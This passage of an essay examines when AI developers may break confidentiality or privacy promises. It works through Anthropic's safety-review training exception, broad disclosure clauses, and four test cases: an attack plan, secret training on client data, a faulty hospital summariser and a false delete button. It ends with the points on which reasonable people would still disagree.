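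The protection depends on how narrow the exception is. Anthropic has a broad exception for consumer conversations flagged for safety review, which applies even to users who have opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the purpose is to improve how the company detects violations and enforces its rules. The privacy policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces adds another purpose, to "advance AI safety research."

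That last purpose sets almost no limit, since a company with a safety mission could describe much of its work that way. That leaves the flag as the only real limit, and Anthropic controls the filter that produces it.

Suppose a user who has opted out holds 500 conversations a year, and the filter flags one in 1,000 at random. The chance that it flags at least one of hers is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If Anthropic made the filter more cautious, so that it flagged one in 100 conversations, the chance that a user with 500 conversations would have at least one flagged would be more than 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The promise's wording would stay the same, but almost every such user would have some conversations it didn't protect. In reality, flags cluster among certain users, so a crime novelist or a nurse would lose much more protection than someone who asks for recipes. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic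 has tuned its filters to collect training data, and there may be good safety reasons for a cautious filter. But users can't check, because they don't know how often the filter flags conversations.

Wording about disclosure can be just as broad. Anthropic's policy on training data and people who don't use its services allows the company to share personal data with the authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property." The company may also do so to enforce its terms or to protect its own rights and property. Many technology companies use similar language. Unlike OpenAI's emergency rule, Anthropic's wording doesn't require an emergency or physical danger to anyone, so it could cover an ordinary business dispute.

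Users also need to notice when an exception changes. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* tells consumers that a July 2026 revision added "clarity around when data may be shared with third parties", but it doesn't list the circumstances, so a user has to compare two long documents to find them.

An exception that protects the customer would name an event outsiders could recognise, such as a threat to kill, and let the developer use only data about that event, and only to deal with it. It would also commit the developer to publishing how often it uses the exception. In response to Tumbler Ridge, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for this kind of openness over more reports to the police.

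### Four test cases

Suppose an AI developer's engineer is fixing a fault in a client's account, with the client's permission, and finds a plan to attack a named railway station on Friday, with a list of weapons and a receipt for some of them. The contract promises confidentiality and has no safety exception. The developer should still call the police, because the danger is specific and close, and asking the client first could alert the attacker. It can hand over only the plan and the account holder's details, and tell the client when the police say it is safe. It would probably owe little in damages, since few courts would punish a company for reporting a planned massacre.

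The case is less clear-cut if the developer found the plan by searching prompts that it had promised not to store. It should still call the police, because the people at the station did nothing wrong. But the discovery doesn't justify the earlier breach, because the developer stored the prompts of thousands of innocent clients without knowing that it would find anything. It owes those clients an explanation, even if newspapers praise it.

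Secret training on client data to improve a safety filter fails almost every condition. A better filter might prevent real attacks, and clients might never notice a loss. But the developer can't name an attack that this week's training would stop. It could ask for volunteers, pay for data, write artificial examples or use conversations that its published terms already allow it to use. The training is also hard to reverse. The secrecy keeps nothing from attackers and mainly prevents clients from refusing, which is good evidence that the developer expects them to refuse.

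With a hospital, by contrast, both keeping and breaking the commitment can hurt people. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, and the developer suspects that the model sometimes leaves out an allergy. If the fault causes one dangerous omission in 10,000 summaries and the hospital produces 2,000 a day, a patient is at risk about once every five days. If the developer suddenly cut off the service, overworked staff might make one dangerous mistake a day until they had rebuilt their old routine, which is five times the rate caused by the fault.

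The developer should tell the hospital immediately and let its clinicians decide what to do. They could check allergies by hand, switch off one feature or move to an older model. Disclosure has no drawback here, since it wouldn't alert an attacker. The developer would have a case for cutting off the service only if the problem were much worse, for instance if an intruder were changing drug doses and nobody at the hospital answered the phone. Even then, it should disable as little as it can and help pay for the extra staff the hospital would need.

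The last developer tells users that it has deleted their data but quietly keeps a copy in case it proves useful, although there is no emergency. The best argument for keeping the copy is that investigators sometimes recognise an attack months later and need old records to trace it. That is a reason to announce a longer storage period, but it doesn't justify telling users that their data has been deleted when it hasn't. Anthropic, for example, has announced that it keeps consumer chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the safety scores attached to them for up to seven.

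A bill before Canada's Parliament raises a public version of this case. It would make companies that provide electronic services keep more metadata about their customers so that the police can ask for it. Matt Hatfield, a critic of the bill quoted in The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026), objected to storing sensitive information on millions of innocent people "just in case police want it one day." The government says investigators need faster access to fight extortion. Because Parliament is debating the bill in public, people who dislike it can write to a senator, whereas the users of the false delete button don't know there is anything to object to.

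### Where reasonable people would still differ

The railway station and the false delete button are easy cases. Most real ones will be closer to Tumbler Ridge, where staff see something alarming but no date or target. Suppose 1,000 people a year have conversations that look that alarming, and two of them go on to attack someone. If the developer reports all 1,000, it sends the police to 998 people who would have hurt nobody, some of them ill or frightened. If it reports only the 50 most explicit, it may miss one of the two attackers. A parent in Tumbler Ridge and a patient who confides violent thoughts to a chatbot because they frighten her could reasonably want different thresholds. Better filters would help, but the developer would still have to decide how many false reports to accept to prevent one attack.

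A legislature could set the threshold with more authority than a company. Canada's Bill C-34 would impose legal duties on chatbot companies, including protocols for conversations about suicide or violence, although it was not yet law at the end of September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Some people would rather leave the threshold to companies, which can adjust it faster, and some worry that a government might later use the same duty against its critics.

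People will also disagree about whether financial harm can justify an override. The exceptions for therapists and email companies don't cover it, probably because money can usually be repaid. But if a payment system stopped for a week, people might be unable to buy food or medicine. Someone who thinks this is likely could want the bank's developer to have an emergency power that a therapist lacks.

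People disagree more deeply about slow dangers. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable within a few years may think the "last good chance" is now, and that a rule designed for murders planned on a particular day can't deal with such a danger. Others will answer that a company with years of warning has time to persuade its customers or a parliament, and that if it fails to persuade them, the company may be wrong.

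Finally, some would reject overrides even under all six conditions, because a developer that believes in the conditions will conclude that its own case meets them. They would allow only exceptions that the customer has already accepted. They would rather forgo a justified override in the rare case that nobody foresaw than let the developer decide which cases qualify. The drawback is that the engineer who finds the plan for Friday would have to keep quiet because her contract requires it.
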